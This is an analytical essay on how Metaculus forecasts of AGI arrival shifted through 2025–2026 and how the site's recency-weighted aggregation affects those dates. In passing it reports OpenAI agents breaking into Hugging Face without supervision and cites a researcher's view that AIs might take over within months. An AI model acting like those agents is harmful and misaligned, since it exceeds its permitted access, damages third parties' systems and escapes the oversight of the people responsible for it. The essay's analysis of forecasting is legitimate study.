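| March 2026 | 11 April 2028 | September 2032, on 15 March |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 (11 November 2026 to March 2032) | February 2033 (20 March 2029 to June 2041) |
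| 26 July or 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 (23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029) | 8 November 2030 (26 March 2028 to October 2036) |
| 6 December 2026 | no reading | 15 April 2030 |

Published accounts of the delay give different lengths because they start from different medians. Wiblin counted from July 2031, the median at the start of 2025, and got about two and a half years. 80,000 Hours reported in February 2026 that the median was two years later than it had been a year before. The delay was more than three and a half years when counted from the low point in February 2025.

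### A delay that began before GPT-5

The general AI median moved from April 2030 to June 2033 by the end of October 2025. Nearly all of that move came before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, which many people found disappointing. *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?*, an explainer for newcomers to AI safety, gives the median as 2033 in July. Wiblin dates the general swing towards later AGI forecasts to the second half of the year, but this median had already moved by then.

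No event that spring obviously explains the move to later dates. The most widely read AI forecast of the period, AI 2027, suggested earlier ones. This scenario, published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research in 2027 and then improving itself very quickly. Wiblin thinks its huge popularity made people expect AGI sooner, although its writers expected the first superhuman programmer about a year and a half later than in their story.

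Part of the delay came from time passing without an announcement. The February 2025 Metaculus curve showed a 25% chance of general AI before 10 October 2026, 595 days away. If that probability was evenly spread, about 10 percentage points of it covered dates that had passed by 30 October 2025. The new median should then have been at the old curve's 55% point, the midpoint of what remained, which was around the end of 2031. This would explain about half of the move to June 2033. The actual share is probably smaller, since few users can have expected general AI in the first few months.

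New forecasters may account for some of the rest. The question had 1,499 forecasters in February and about 1,800 in October. If everybody counted equally, and the earlier users allowed for the months that had passed but otherwise kept their views, the 300 newcomers would have had to put about three-quarters of their probability after mid-2033 to move the median there, which would make them sceptical, but not implausibly so. Other possible causes are Metaculus's automatic withdrawal of forecasts that users do not renew and a change to the question's closing date.

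### What changed after GPT-5

The median forecast on the weakly general AI question moved thirteen days earlier, from 2 May 2027 on 18 July, shortly before GPT-5's release, to 19 April 2027 on 31 August, shortly after it. Both quartiles moved later by less than a month, and the probability of dates after January 2200 rose from 1.5% to 2.3%. Perhaps a few users had become more doubtful, but most had not reacted.

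The delay on that question came in the next two months. By 30 October the median was 17 October 2027, six months later than at the end of August. The passage of time alone would account for roughly two of those months. The other four probably reflect the gloomier mood of that autumn, to which GPT-5 had contributed. Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recalls that GPT-5 almost exactly matched the existing trend in capabilities, but that the public saw it as a flop.

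People who studied the trend closely also gave later dates. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to about 15%, and his probability for the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%.

His main evidence was the "time horizon" that the evaluation group METR measures. METR gives AI systems software tasks and records how long each takes a skilled person. A model's horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. At the start of 2025, Greenblatt had thought there was a reasonable case that the horizon would reach eight hours by August, because companies were putting far more computing power into reinforcement learning, the method behind the reasoning models. The horizon did not reach eight hours by then. It was doubling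 about every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer run.

AI was improving faster than before, but Greenblatt still moved his dates later because he had allowed for much faster progress. He now gave only about a 25% chance that AI would do month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028, which would require the length of tasks AI can do to double every 96 days. If Metaculus users had also come to expect faster progress after o3, their medians could have moved later for the same reason, even in a year of rapid progress.

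### The arguments for later dates

When Wiblin reviewed the reasons in January 2026, he put the most weight on the limits of reasoning models. During 2025 the models got much better at mathematics and programming, where answers can be checked, but that skill mostly did not carry over to messier work. They still could not reliably book a flight or organise an event. This is probably the argument most relevant to the general AI question, since assembling an unfamiliar model car is also messy work and is harder to check than a sum.

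He also argued that companies could not repeat the gains. He attributed more than two-thirds of the improvement to letting models think for longer, which costs money every time somebody asks a question. Going from no thinking time to one minute was affordable, but the world did not have enough chips to give every user's question a hundred minutes. More reinforcement learning was expensive too. A model may write hundreds of pages of reasoning and then learn only whether its final answer was right, not which steps had helped or gone wrong. Toby Ord, a philosopher who has analysed the costs of AI training, estimated that this method might use computing power only a millionth as efficiently as the older method of predicting the next word.

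Other complaints were older. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel observed that models were becoming impressive as fast as the optimists had predicted, but were becoming useful only at the slower pace the sceptics had predicted. They did not learn on the job as a new employee does. The AI 2027 team found that it had not fully allowed for AI improvements getting harder to find, and correcting this moved its forecasts one to two years later.

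Wiblin was not sure his explanation was right. AI companies had run into diminishing returns before, and each time they had found something else to scale up. One of his main arguments weakened in July 2026, when he reported an analysis by Redwood Research. It found that as models took on longer tasks, their cost stayed at about 3% of what a person would cost for the same work. The models were thinking for longer mainly because people gave them bigger jobs. Wiblin no longer expected the cost of thinking time to hold AI back much over the next few years.

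AI progress had not slowed down either. Wiblin cites an Epoch AI index, combining about 40 benchmarks, on which progress since September 2024 has been two to three times as fast as from 2022 to 2024. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with actual progress over the 18 months up to October 2026 and found that superforecasters, AI experts and Todd himself had all expected too little. For roughly the first half of that period, the Metaculus medians were moving later or staying late.

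The delay on the weakly general AI question had a simpler reason: nobody announced a system that passed the four tests. In July 2025, users had given a 25% chance that somebody would do so by 28 December. That date passed, and so did 29 January 2026, which a smaller group of users had given as their median date for AI learning Montezuma's Revenge.

### Coding agents and a slow response

The mood among programmers changed in December 2025. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, had called AI agents "slop" in October and said making them work would take a decade. Two months later, after trying new coding agents, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Wiblin attributes the change to Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model that tens of thousands of programmers were using through Claude Code, the company's coding tool. Programmers could now leave it to work alone on a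 large project without expecting it to fail in the first few minutes.

As far as Wiblin could tell, nobody had solved the problems that sceptics had listed in the autumn, such as learning on the job, but more training had made each step more reliable, so long chains of steps no longer failed. Assembling a model Ferrari also depends on the reliability of each step in a long chain, but success at coding does not show that robots have become more reliable.

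The general AI median moved earlier that winter, from November 2033 on 29 January to April 2033 on 26 February and September 2032 on 15 March. Coding agents are the most likely cause of this fourteen-month shift. But an archived copy of Metaculus' list of AI questions from 20 June showed that the median had moved back to February 2033. Unless that list was already some weeks old, the spring's news had produced no lasting change.

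Specialists revised their forecasts sooner. The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. On 2 April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Daniel Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's by a similar amount. Kokotajlo now thought that METR's time horizon was doubling every four months instead of every five and a half. Opus 4.6, the next Claude model, had also impressed him enough that he cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one.

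None of this affected the median forecast for weakly general AI. The median date was just under two years away on 30 October 2025 and just over two years away on 20 June 2026. It moved eight months later over those eight months, as expected under the constant-chance pattern when there is no AI news.

One reason may be that few Metaculus users came back to revise their forecasts. The general AI question had 650 comments on 15 March and 654 in the June listing. The votes on the question's "key factors" also had little to do with the winter's main news. In March, a war over Taiwan had 84 votes and strong American regulation had 52, but reliable agents had only ten.

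### The large fall of 2026

At the next reading, the Metaculus forecast for general AI was 8 November 2030, 27 months earlier than in June. The forecast for weakly general AI was 3 September 2027, almost ten months earlier.

The archived listing carries two dates, 26 July and 26 October 2026, and the evidence does not settle which one these forecasts date from. The early quartile for weakly general AI was 23 September 2026, which favours July, because by late October that date would have been in the past. The question allows past dates, but in the other readings since the end of 2024 this quartile was always at least four months in the future. The number of comments favours October. The question gained 52 comments between 30 October 2025 and 20 June 2026, and another 65 by the time of this listing. Those 65 comments would be a little more than twice the earlier rate if the listing is from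 October, but eight times that rate if it is from July.

If the listing is from July, the general AI median fell by more than two years in about five weeks, and no event in the autumn can have caused the fall. If it is from October, users had four months of news to react to. Either way, the fall came before the AI Futures Project's announcement of 10 November, which the question page now lists as a key factor.

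Wiblin recorded his second review on 3 July, so it gives a good idea of what people who followed AI were discussing near the start of this interval. Several developments had led him to expect AGI sooner:

- Useful agents had arrived about a year before he expected them.
- Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of $47 billion in May, after growth that hardly anybody had predicted.
- Anthropic reported that Claude wrote 80% of the code it merged, and that each employee was shipping eight times as much code as 18 months earlier.
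- On Anthropic's own index of capabilities, its Mythos model had brought six months of progress in three.

Wiblin discounted some of this. Mythos was probably a much larger model than its predecessors, perhaps five times the size. Over the next two months progress returned to its earlier rate, even though Anthropic's researchers were by then using Mythos in their work. He treated Mythos as a one-off gain of about three months, the kind that may recur whenever a company trains a new largest model. He also pointed out that programming is only one part of AI research, and that writing more code does not speed up the rest.

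In May an unreleased OpenAI model had disproved a well-known conjecture about the unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Most mathematicians had believed the conjecture and not tried hard to refute it. The model used a technique from a distant branch of mathematics and completed an argument that one mathematician had started and abandoned as too laborious. Wiblin found the result impressive, but it did not change his dates, since he already assumed that AI would become superhuman at mathematics. Neither Metaculus question requires original mathematics, so the result could move the medians only by changing users' general view of AI.

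The evidence about ordinary business worried him least. The company Andon Labs had put AI models in charge of a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. The café's AI manager hired two baristas and arranged electricity and broadband, but it sometimes failed to order food in time and once bought 120 eggs although the kitchen had no way to cook them. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. Lapses like these would also count against an AI in Barnett's conversation and robot tests.

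Altogether, Wiblin's AGI forecast moved about one year earlier in the first half of 2026, and he thought this was typical of the people he read. Soon after he recorded the review, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The break-in showed how much a group of agents could do without supervision and may also have moved some forecasts.

The fall in the Metaculus forecast was more than twice as large as Wiblin's shift, and specialists made no comparable change in late summer. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* on 16 August that their forecasts had moved only slightly earlier since the spring. The most likely explanation is that many Metaculus users were catching up on nine months of news at once.

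### The report on automated AI research

In the autumn, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. It guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the acceleration.

From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI accounted for a factor of 1.7 in the acceleration, presumably because 2 to the power 0.8 is about 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of a factor that large by November. They estimated that the acceleration was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

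Their forecasts moved earlier accordingly. They say a superhuman AI researcher exists roughly when a company would prefer automated researchers alone to the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the team, gave a 50% chance that this would happen before 2029. In November, every member thought it would probably happen in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

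They reached these dates in several ways. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gave the second half of 2027. Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic had automated gave late 2027, and employees' estimates of how much AI sped up their work gave mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their full model that matched METR's estimate for November, the median was February 2027. Runs that also had to match a slower rate in May gave later dates. Most of the methods start from Anthropic's data, so they are not independent. The team published quickly and warned of possible errors.

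Other forecasters revised their dates in the same weeks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Patel, whose doubts had been prominent a year earlier, now expected superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thought that AIs might take over within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz himself put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below one half. He worried that some people were overreacting, and thought many of them were making corrections they should have made months before. Forecasters had also argued about whether they were overreacting or correcting late after the forecast dates fell in April 2022.

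In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) describes at first endorsing METR's findings, then becoming less comfortable with the conclusions people drew from them. METR had measured how far AI was speeding up AI research, but not whether automated research would lead quickly to AI that beats human experts at everything else. Sceptics doubt that second step because they expect it to depend on data from fields outside AI, which a faster research team cannot simply produce. Tadepalli also thought more computing power for experiments was a likely cause of Anthropic's acceleration.

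This objection applies especially to the general AI question, because it includes a robot test. If the AI Futures Project is right about white-collar work, users who expect general AI in 2030 may be allowing for the extra time robotics will take. Or they may not believe the project's forecast.

On 6 December 2026 the question's key factors included the AI Futures Project's post, labelled "Hastens". At least one user therefore connected the post with the forecast, but this does not show how many users changed their dates because of it. The median date was seven months earlier than at the previous reading, but other AI news came out in the same weeks, so the share of that change due to METR's report is unknown.

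### How large the 2026 falls were

The falls of 2026 were much smaller than those of 2022, when the general AI median moved from mid-2057, as reported by The Decoder, to April 2038 in under three months. But by 2026 the median dates were also much closer, so the table shows each fall relative to the wait, counted as before from the date of the second reading to the median date at the first.

| Main news between the readings | General AI before | General AI after | Change in the median | Change in the wait |
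|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM, Gato, LaMDA 2 | mid-2057 (about the end of March 2022) | April 2038 (June 2022) | 19 years earlier | 55% shorter |
| ChatGPT, GPT-4 | 2040 (31 October 2022) | about 2033 (24 March 2023) | about 7 years earlier | about 40% shorter |
| o3, DeepSeek R1 | 1 January 2032 (around the end of 2024) | 4 April 2030 (22 February 2025) | 21 months earlier | 25% shorter |
| Coding agents | November 2033 (29 January 2026) | September 2032 (15 March 2026) | 14 months earlier | 15% shorter |
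| Several, including the Hugging Face break-in | February 2033 (20 June 2026) | 8 November 2030 (26 July or 26 October 2026) | 27 months earlier | 35% or 36% shorter |
| METR's report on Anthropic | 8 November 2030 (26 July or 26 October 2026) | 15 April 2030 (6 December 2026) | 7 months earlier | 14% shorter |

On this measure, the 2026 fall was nearly as big as the one that came with ChatGPT and GPT-4, and bigger than the one after o3. The forecast wait for general AI shrank by 52% between January 2026, when the predicted date was at a late point, and December. The fall in spring 2022 was about as large but took a quarter of the time.

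The effect is sharper for the weakly general AI question. Its median moved earlier by less than ten months after June 2026, compared with almost eleven years in April 2022. But the wait until the median date shrank by 42% if the later reading is from July, or by 49% if it is from October, which is close to the 52% of April 2022.

### A narrower range

The interquartile range for general AI roughly halved, from 16.7 years in October 2025 to 12.2 years in June 2026 and 8.5 years in the July or October reading.

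Most of the early narrowing came from the late quartile, which moved from June 2045 to June 2041 between October 2025 and June 2026. Over the same period the median moved only four months earlier, and the early quartile moved five months later. The news of that winter and spring therefore mainly affected users who had expected general AI in the 2040s, who brought their dates forward or stopped forecasting. In the large drop that followed, the early quartile moved one year earlier and the late quartile more than four and a half years earlier.

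Users were about as uncertain as before relative to the median wait. The range was 2.2 times that wait in October 2025 and 2.0 or 2.1 times in the later reading, depending on when that reading was taken. The ratio was about the same at the end of 2024, when the median forecast was 2032.

On the weakly general AI question, the range widened from 4.4 years in August 2025 to about 5.3 in June 2026, then narrowed to 3.1. The medians of the two questions also moved closer together, from 68 months apart in October 2025 to 38 months apart in the July or October 2026 reading. Between the same two readings, Metaculus's separate forecast for the time from weakly general AI to superintelligence fell from 32.8 months to 28.1. In October 2025, the three forecasts together implied that superintelligence would arrive almost three years before an AI could pass Barnett's tests. By the later reading, that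 gap had shrunk to about ten months.

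## How the calculation of the community forecast shaped the dates

The formula for the median dates weights recent forecasts far more heavily than old ones. About 1,900 people have forecast on the general AI question. If all their forecasts still stand, the newest 60 affect the date about as much as the other 1,840 combined. Metaculus has also changed several rules since 2020, and one change may have moved the general AI dates by itself.

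### The weights

Metaculus calculates the community prediction in four steps:

1. It keeps only the latest forecast from each user.
2. It numbers these forecasts from the oldest (1) to the newest (*N*).
3. It gives forecast number *n* a weight proportional to e to the power of √*n*, where e is about 2.718.
4. It combines the forecasts using these weights.

When a question has 1,900 forecasts, the newest has 1.2% of the total weight, about 22 times what it would have if all forecasts counted equally. A forecast 60 places back has half as much weight as the newest, one 200 places back a little under a tenth, and one 500 places back about 1/480. The newest 44 forecasts together have about 40% of the total weight, the newest 60 about half, and the newest 200 about 91%. The oldest 950 together have about two millionths of the total.

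The figure of 44 is the square root of 1,900. Metaculus's rule of thumb is that on a question with *N* forecasters, roughly √*N* of them have to make or update a forecast to change the community prediction substantially. As a question gains forecasters, this number rises but its share of the total falls. The table applies the formula to forecaster counts from different years.

| Question and date | Forecasters | Newest forecasts holding half the weight | Share of all forecasters |
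|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI, early 2020 | about 20 | about 5 | 25% |
| Weakly general AI, April 2022 | 298 | about 22 | 7% |
| General AI, June 2022 | 239 | about 20 | 8% |
| General AI, February 2025 | 1,499 | about 52 | 3% |
| General AI, 2026 | about 1,900 | about 60 | 3% |

In the summer of 2022, the median date for general AI rose by seven years and then fell by three, without any obvious news to explain it. At the time, about 20 people held half the weight in the community forecast. A few of them changing their minds, or a few newcomers with unusual views, could have caused much of that swing.

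These counts include everyone who has ever forecast, but the formula uses only the forecasts still in effect. If only 1,000 of the 1,900 forecasters had a forecast still in effect, the newest 42 forecasts would have half the total weight.

The weights depend on the order of the forecasts, not their age. The newest 60 hold half the weight whether users made them last night or over the past year. A user can move back to the top of the order by resubmitting an unchanged forecast, which Metaculus calls reaffirming it. Someone who reaffirms every week keeps close to 1% of the weight, while someone who forecast only once, in 2021, has almost none.

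### Averaging curves instead of dates

On a yes-or-no question, the community prediction is a weighted median of the users' probabilities. On a date question, Metaculus stores each user's forecast as 201 points on a cumulative curve, which gives the chance that the event will have happened by each date. It takes the weighted average of the users' curves at every point, and the community median is the date at which the averaged curve reaches 50%.

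This median can differ from the middle forecaster's date. Suppose three users have equal weight. Ana expects general AI soon and is fairly sure, Ben is in the middle, and Carla expects it late but is very unsure.

| Chance of general AI by the end of | 2028 | 2032 | 2034 | 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50% | 95% | 98% | 99% |
| Ben | 10% | 39% | 50% | 98% |
| Carla | 6% | 16% | 20% | 50% |
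| Average | 22% | 50% | 56% | 82% |

Ana, Ben and Carla have medians at the ends of 2028, 2034 and 2060, but their averaged curve reaches 50% at the end of 2032, two years before Ben's median. Ana assigns nearly all her probability to dates up to 2034 and Carla assigns a fifth of hers, so the average by then is above Ben's 50%. If Ana had been unsure and Carla certain, the combined median could have been later than Ben's.

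*Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* distinguishes this method, probability averaging, from quantile averaging, which averages the dates at which the curves reach a given probability. For the three medians above, quantile averaging would give August 2041, because Carla's 2060 counts in full. It also can't include anyone who thinks AGI will probably never arrive, since that person has no median date.

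On the AGI questions, people who expect an early date probably tend to have narrow curves, like Ana. A curve centred on 2028 has to be narrow, at least on its early side, because 2028 is so close, whereas someone whose median is 2060 can spread probability over a century. If so, the published medians are somewhat earlier than the date the typical forecaster would give.

Averaging also makes some changes of mind almost invisible. If Carla moved her median from 2060 to 2050 but kept her chances up to 2034 the same, the combined median would not move, because only the later part of the combined curve would change.

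*Metaculus and medians* gives an example of how much information a median can leave out. In 2022, 203 Metaculus users forecast that year's monkeypox infections. The headline figure, the median of their combined forecast, was about 248,000, but the average was about 1.7 million, and the forecast gave a 10% chance of at least 4.95 million. Someone planning for an epidemic needs to know about the large outcomes. The essay accepts that the median matters more than the average for AGI, but says the tails matter too. It suggests that users probably set their quartiles with care and gave much less thought to the tails.

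### Sudden jumps

Suppose that the community prediction for the general AI question has a median of November 2030. A new model comes out, and sixty users return and now give a 70% chance of general AI by that date, while all other forecasts stay the same. The recency weights would raise the combined chance from 50% to about 60%, and equal weights would raise it to 50.6%. The curve displayed in mid to late 2026 had about 0.8% of its probability in each month before the median, so the recency-weighted median would move about a year earlier, and the equally weighted one less than a month earlier.

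By the same calculation, a small group of users catching up on the news could have caused the large fall in the median date in 2026. In June, the community forecast gave a 25% chance of AGI by March 2029 and 50% by February 2033, or about 35% by November 2030 if the probability was spread evenly between those dates. Sixty returning users could have moved the median to November 2030 by giving an average chance of 64% by that date. With equal weights, it would have taken about 970 users giving the same average. The fall therefore does not mean that most of the 1,900 forecasters had changed their minds.

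Users who return after a release are unlikely to be a random sample, because those impressed by the new model have more reason to revise their forecasts than those who thought it unimportant. The forecasts of users who don't return still lose influence, since a forecast's weight roughly halves each time sixty newer ones arrive. The community prediction therefore probably exaggerates the reaction to big news. The disappointment that followed GPT-5 in 2025 may have had too much influence for the same reason.

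The design of the site reinforces this. By default Metaculus sorts its questions by activity, so a burst of comments or new forecasts brings a question to the top of the homepage, where more people see it. They also see the current community prediction before they make their own, except when a question has just opened. In *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?*, a forecaster says they are slow to revise their forecasts, do so when a question reaches the front page, and then usually move towards the crowd. If many users behave like this, some of the sixty newest forecasts are partly copies of the others.

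The weights can also give newcomers more influence than their share of the forecasters, which makes them a better explanation for past changes. About 70 people joined the weakly general AI question around April 2022, and they made up a fifth of its forecasters. If their forecasts alternated with those of returning users, the newcomers held nearly half the weight. They could then have moved the median from 2039 to 2032 by giving an average chance of about two-thirds to weakly general AI arriving by 2032, even if every returning user had reaffirmed an old forecast.

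The weighting also affects how easily the 300 newcomers to the general AI question could account for the delay of 2025. If every forecaster had equal weight, the newcomers would have needed to put about three-quarters of their probability after mid-2033. If the newcomers together had half the total weight, they would have needed to put only about 55% there, which is an ordinary opinion.

### The Metaculus Prediction

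From June 2017, Metaculus ran a second aggregate, the Metaculus Prediction, which gave more weight to users who had forecast accurately in the past. On yes-or-no questions, it also moved the result closer to 0% or 100%, which helps when a crowd is too cautious. Metaculus did not disclose the exact method. According to *Forecasting skill of a crowd-prediction platform* (2023), the site usually hid this forecast while a question was open.

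Metaculus retired the Metaculus Prediction in November 2024, though users can still look it up in the Aggregation Explorer. The retirement cannot have caused the fall in the general AI median that began shortly afterward, following o3, because both AGI questions have been open throughout and the dates people quoted came from the community prediction, whose formula did not use track records.

There is also no sign that automated forecasters moved the dates. Metaculus has run tournaments in which AI bots compete since 2024, but it excludes bots from its aggregates by default.

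### Withdrawn forecasts

By February 2025, users could withdraw a forecast they no longer wanted to keep. A withdrawal can change the community prediction even though nobody has changed their mind. In an example from the Metaculus FAQ, three people forecast 80%, 60% and 20% on a yes-or-no question, and the community prediction is 60%. When the person who forecast 60% withdraws, it becomes 50%. Withdrawals do not change earlier values of the community prediction.

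A related feature, auto-withdrawal, sends users a reminder and then removes their forecast after a set time unless they update or reaffirm it. The default time is 10% of the question's lifetime, but users can choose another percentage. Metaculus' *News* page carries a post dated 18 June 2025 about important updates to auto-withdrawal. The timing suggests that these updates may have affected the general AI median, which moved from April 2030 in February 2025 to 2033 by July.

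But the default period was far too long to have had this effect. The general AI question was then due to close in December 2199, so it had a lifetime of 179 years and each forecast would expire after about 18 years. Even the oldest forecast would not have expired until 2038. The weakly general AI question has a similar lifetime. The FAQ gives no upper limit on the period, but one could exist.

If the community forecast had excluded forecasts more than a year old, in June 2025 it would have left out those made before June 2024, when the median was about 2032. It would have kept the forecasts that users made after o3, which had brought the median down to 2030. The limit should therefore have made the date earlier, if it had any effect. Only a limit of a few months would have removed the post-o3 forecasts and moved the median later. Such a limit should also have affected the weakly general AI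 question, but that question's median moved only about six and a half months later between the start of 2025 and 18 July, which the passage of time alone can explain.

Removing very old forecasts makes almost no difference to the community prediction directly, because recency weighting already gives them so little weight. If the oldest 900 of 1,900 forecasts disappeared, only about a millionth of the total weight would be lost. But the remaining 1,000 would be renumbered, and the newest 42 would then hold half the weight instead of the newest 60, so the median would depend on even fewer people.

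### The new closing date

Between October 2025 and February 2026, the scheduled closing date of the general AI question moved from December 2199 to January 2080. This shortened the question's lifetime from 179 years to 59, and the default time before a forecast expires from 18 years to about six. The first forecasts, from August 2020, would therefore have started to expire around the start of August 2026, possibly just as the median was falling. Forecasts that old had practically no weight left, so their expiry would not explain the fall.

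The change also made the question more worthwhile for forecasters, because their scores depend on how long it is scheduled to run. If general AI arrived on 8 November 2030, a forecaster who had held a perfect forecast from the first day would earn about 31 points instead of 10, and one who adopted it at the end of 2026 would earn about 12 instead of 4.

The change's effect on the curves is less clear. A question's closing date and the range of dates on which users draw their curves are separate settings. If Metaculus changed only the closing date, the curves stayed as they were. If it also ended the range at 2080, it had to deal with the probability that users had placed after that date. Metaculus allows a question to have an open upper end, where users must leave at least 0.1% of their probability beyond the last date. The site could have moved all the probability after 2080 there without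 changing the median.

The dates would have moved if the site had instead dropped the probability after 2080 and scaled up the rest to make 100%. Suppose that users had put 10% after 2080 in October 2025, and that another 5% covered the months until June 2026, which then passed without an announcement. The remaining 85% would have its median at the point where the October curve had reached 47.5%, and its quartiles at the 26.25% and 68.75% points. If the probability in each stretch of the October curve was evenly spread, this calculation gives:

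| General AI, October 2025 to June 2026 | Calculated change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Early quartile | 3 months later | 5 months later |
| Median | 5 to 6 months earlier | 4 months earlier |
| Late quartile | 3 years earlier | 4 years earlier |

The match is fairly close. Without the cut at 2080, the passage of time should have moved all three dates later, as happened on the weakly general AI question between August 2025 and June 2026. So a change of settings may have caused part of the narrowing of the general AI range that winter, rather than a change of mind among users who had expected general AI in the 2040s.

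The evidence is weak, however. The 10% is an assumption, and the more sceptical users could have brought their dates forward because of coding agents while the others kept theirs. A cut would also have lowered the median by about a year in one step and then kept it lower. Instead, the median fell seven months between 29 January and 26 February 2026 and another seven by 15 March, then rose five months by June. Even if the settings contributed, they cannot explain the much larger fall after June, when the closing date had already changed.

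Metaculus's records could show whether the settings moved the dates. For every change in a community prediction, the site stores the combined curve and the number of forecasters who contributed to it. A jump in all three dates at the same moment, with no new forecasts, would suggest that the settings were the cause.

### Which forecasts deserve more weight

The main argument for recency weighting is that old forecasts lack recent information. Hundreds of people forecast general AI before GPT-4, and many of them probably never updated their forecasts. The default auto-withdrawal period was too long to remove these forecasts, so under equal weights they would still count as much as new ones. The equally weighted median would change mainly as new people joined, and could take years to reflect information that every active forecaster already had.

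Recency weighting has the opposite weakness, since it gives newer forecasts more weight even when they are no better informed. Someone who spends ten seconds on the slider gets more weight than someone who wrote a careful analysis a month earlier, if enough forecasts have arrived in between. A commenter quoted in *Metaculus and medians* complained that an expert cannot stake more on a forecast, as they could in a market, and so counts no more than somebody who is making things up. On a date question, forecasters can gain some influence by drawing a narrow curve or reaffirming often, whether or not they are experts.

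Researchers can use resolved questions to test how much the method of calculation affects accuracy. They usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared error of a yes-or-no probability. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25.

Hassoun, MacKay and Powell (2025), in *Kairosis*, compared several ways of combining forecasts on 650 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Individual forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.179. Combining them helped a great deal, but favouring recent ones did not necessarily help any further:

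| Weighting | Brier score of the weighted median |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.143 |
| Newest 20% of forecasts only | 0.143 |
| Weights that decay exponentially | 0.151 |
| Kairosis | 0.137 |

Kairosis, the method they proposed, estimates when the crowd's forecasts last shifted. For each point in the sequence of forecasts, it calculates the probability that the forecasts before and after come from different distributions. It then weights each forecast by the probability that it came after the most recent shift. On a question about whether Donald Trump would still be president in 2019, forecasts shifted in early August 2017. Two months later, the method gave forecasts made after the shift weights of 0.8 to 1, and earlier ones less than 0.25. If it finds no shift, it gives older forecasts gradually less weight.

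Neither of the two simpler recency methods was Metaculus's own formula. The questions had 893 forecasts on average, and with that many, Metaculus's formula would put half the weight on about the newest 41. The exponential method put half on about the newest seven, while the method that kept only the newest 20% put half on about 90. Metaculus's formula therefore favors recent forecasts more than one of these methods and less than the other. One of the two did worse than equal weights, and the other did about the same.

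A separate comparison, which did use Metaculus's formula, was more favourable to recency weighting. On about 850 resolved yes-or-no questions, weighting by recency beat equal weights, and weighting by track record beat both. A mild preference for new forecasts probably helps a little, while a strong one probably hurts. Recency weighting may help more on the AGI questions than in either test, because the questions that Hassoun and his colleagues used were open for only 145 days on average, which gave forecasts much less time to become outdated than they would have over six years.

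Scott Alexander noticed that one community prediction about the war in Ukraine fell almost every day, and wondered whether old forecasts were making it react too slowly. If so, anyone could have predicted the next day's fall. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* tested this on about 1,000 yes-or-no questions by checking whether a rise on one day made a rise on the next more likely. In general, a rise made a fall the next day more likely, apparently because forecasts on small questions are noisy and tend to reverse. On the largest questions, a rise made another rise slightly more likely, with a correlation of perhaps 0.1, but this effect disappeared within two days.

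A steady decline can also be reasonable, just as an AGI date can move later when nothing is announced. One commenter compared it to a bet that a ten-sided die will show a zero within ten daily rolls, which becomes less likely to win with each roll that isn't a zero. Either way, a day-to-day test would miss the kind of slowness that seems most likely on the AGI questions, where users may take months to return.

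The Metaculus Prediction, which weights forecasts by forecasters' track records, is slightly more accurate on average than the community prediction. *Exploring Metaculus Community Predictions* gives their Brier scores across all Metaculus questions as 0.122 and 0.127, where lower is better. On questions that resolved in 2021, the scores were 0.107 and 0.108. The gap was larger for yes-or-no questions about AI, but for AI questions with a date or number as the answer, which aggregate did better depended on the scoring method.

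Giving the best forecasters more weight works better than counting only their forecasts. A Metaculus employee recalculated the community prediction using just the 5 to 30 participants with the best records on each question. On questions with at least 100 forecasters, these small groups did worse on average than the whole crowd. On questions with more than 200, they also did worse than the rest of the crowd did without them. Both AGI questions have many times that number of forecasters, so using only the thirty best would probably not improve the dates. However, the test covered only yes-or-no questions.

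These differences in accuracy are small, but the choice of method could change an AGI date by years. On a question that resolves within months, most users roughly agree, so any sensible average gives about the same probability. Forecasts of AGI range from next year to never, so changing the weights moves the median date a long way.

Nobody seems to have published an equally weighted or accuracy-weighted median for either AGI question. The closest substitute for an accuracy-weighted median is a forecast by people chosen for their track records, such as the Samotsvety team. Their January 2023 forecast put AGI about five years later than the Metaculus median for general AI. They used a somewhat different definition, so part of that gap doesn't reflect a difference in skill.

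Metaculus lets registered users download a question's unweighted history along with the standard one, so an equally weighted median would be easy to obtain. If that median also fell by several years in April 2022, many forecasters must have changed their minds or joined with early dates. If it hardly moved, most of the fall in the standard forecast came from a few dozen people and the formula that gave their forecasts more weight.

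## How Metaculus forecasts of nearer AI milestones turned out

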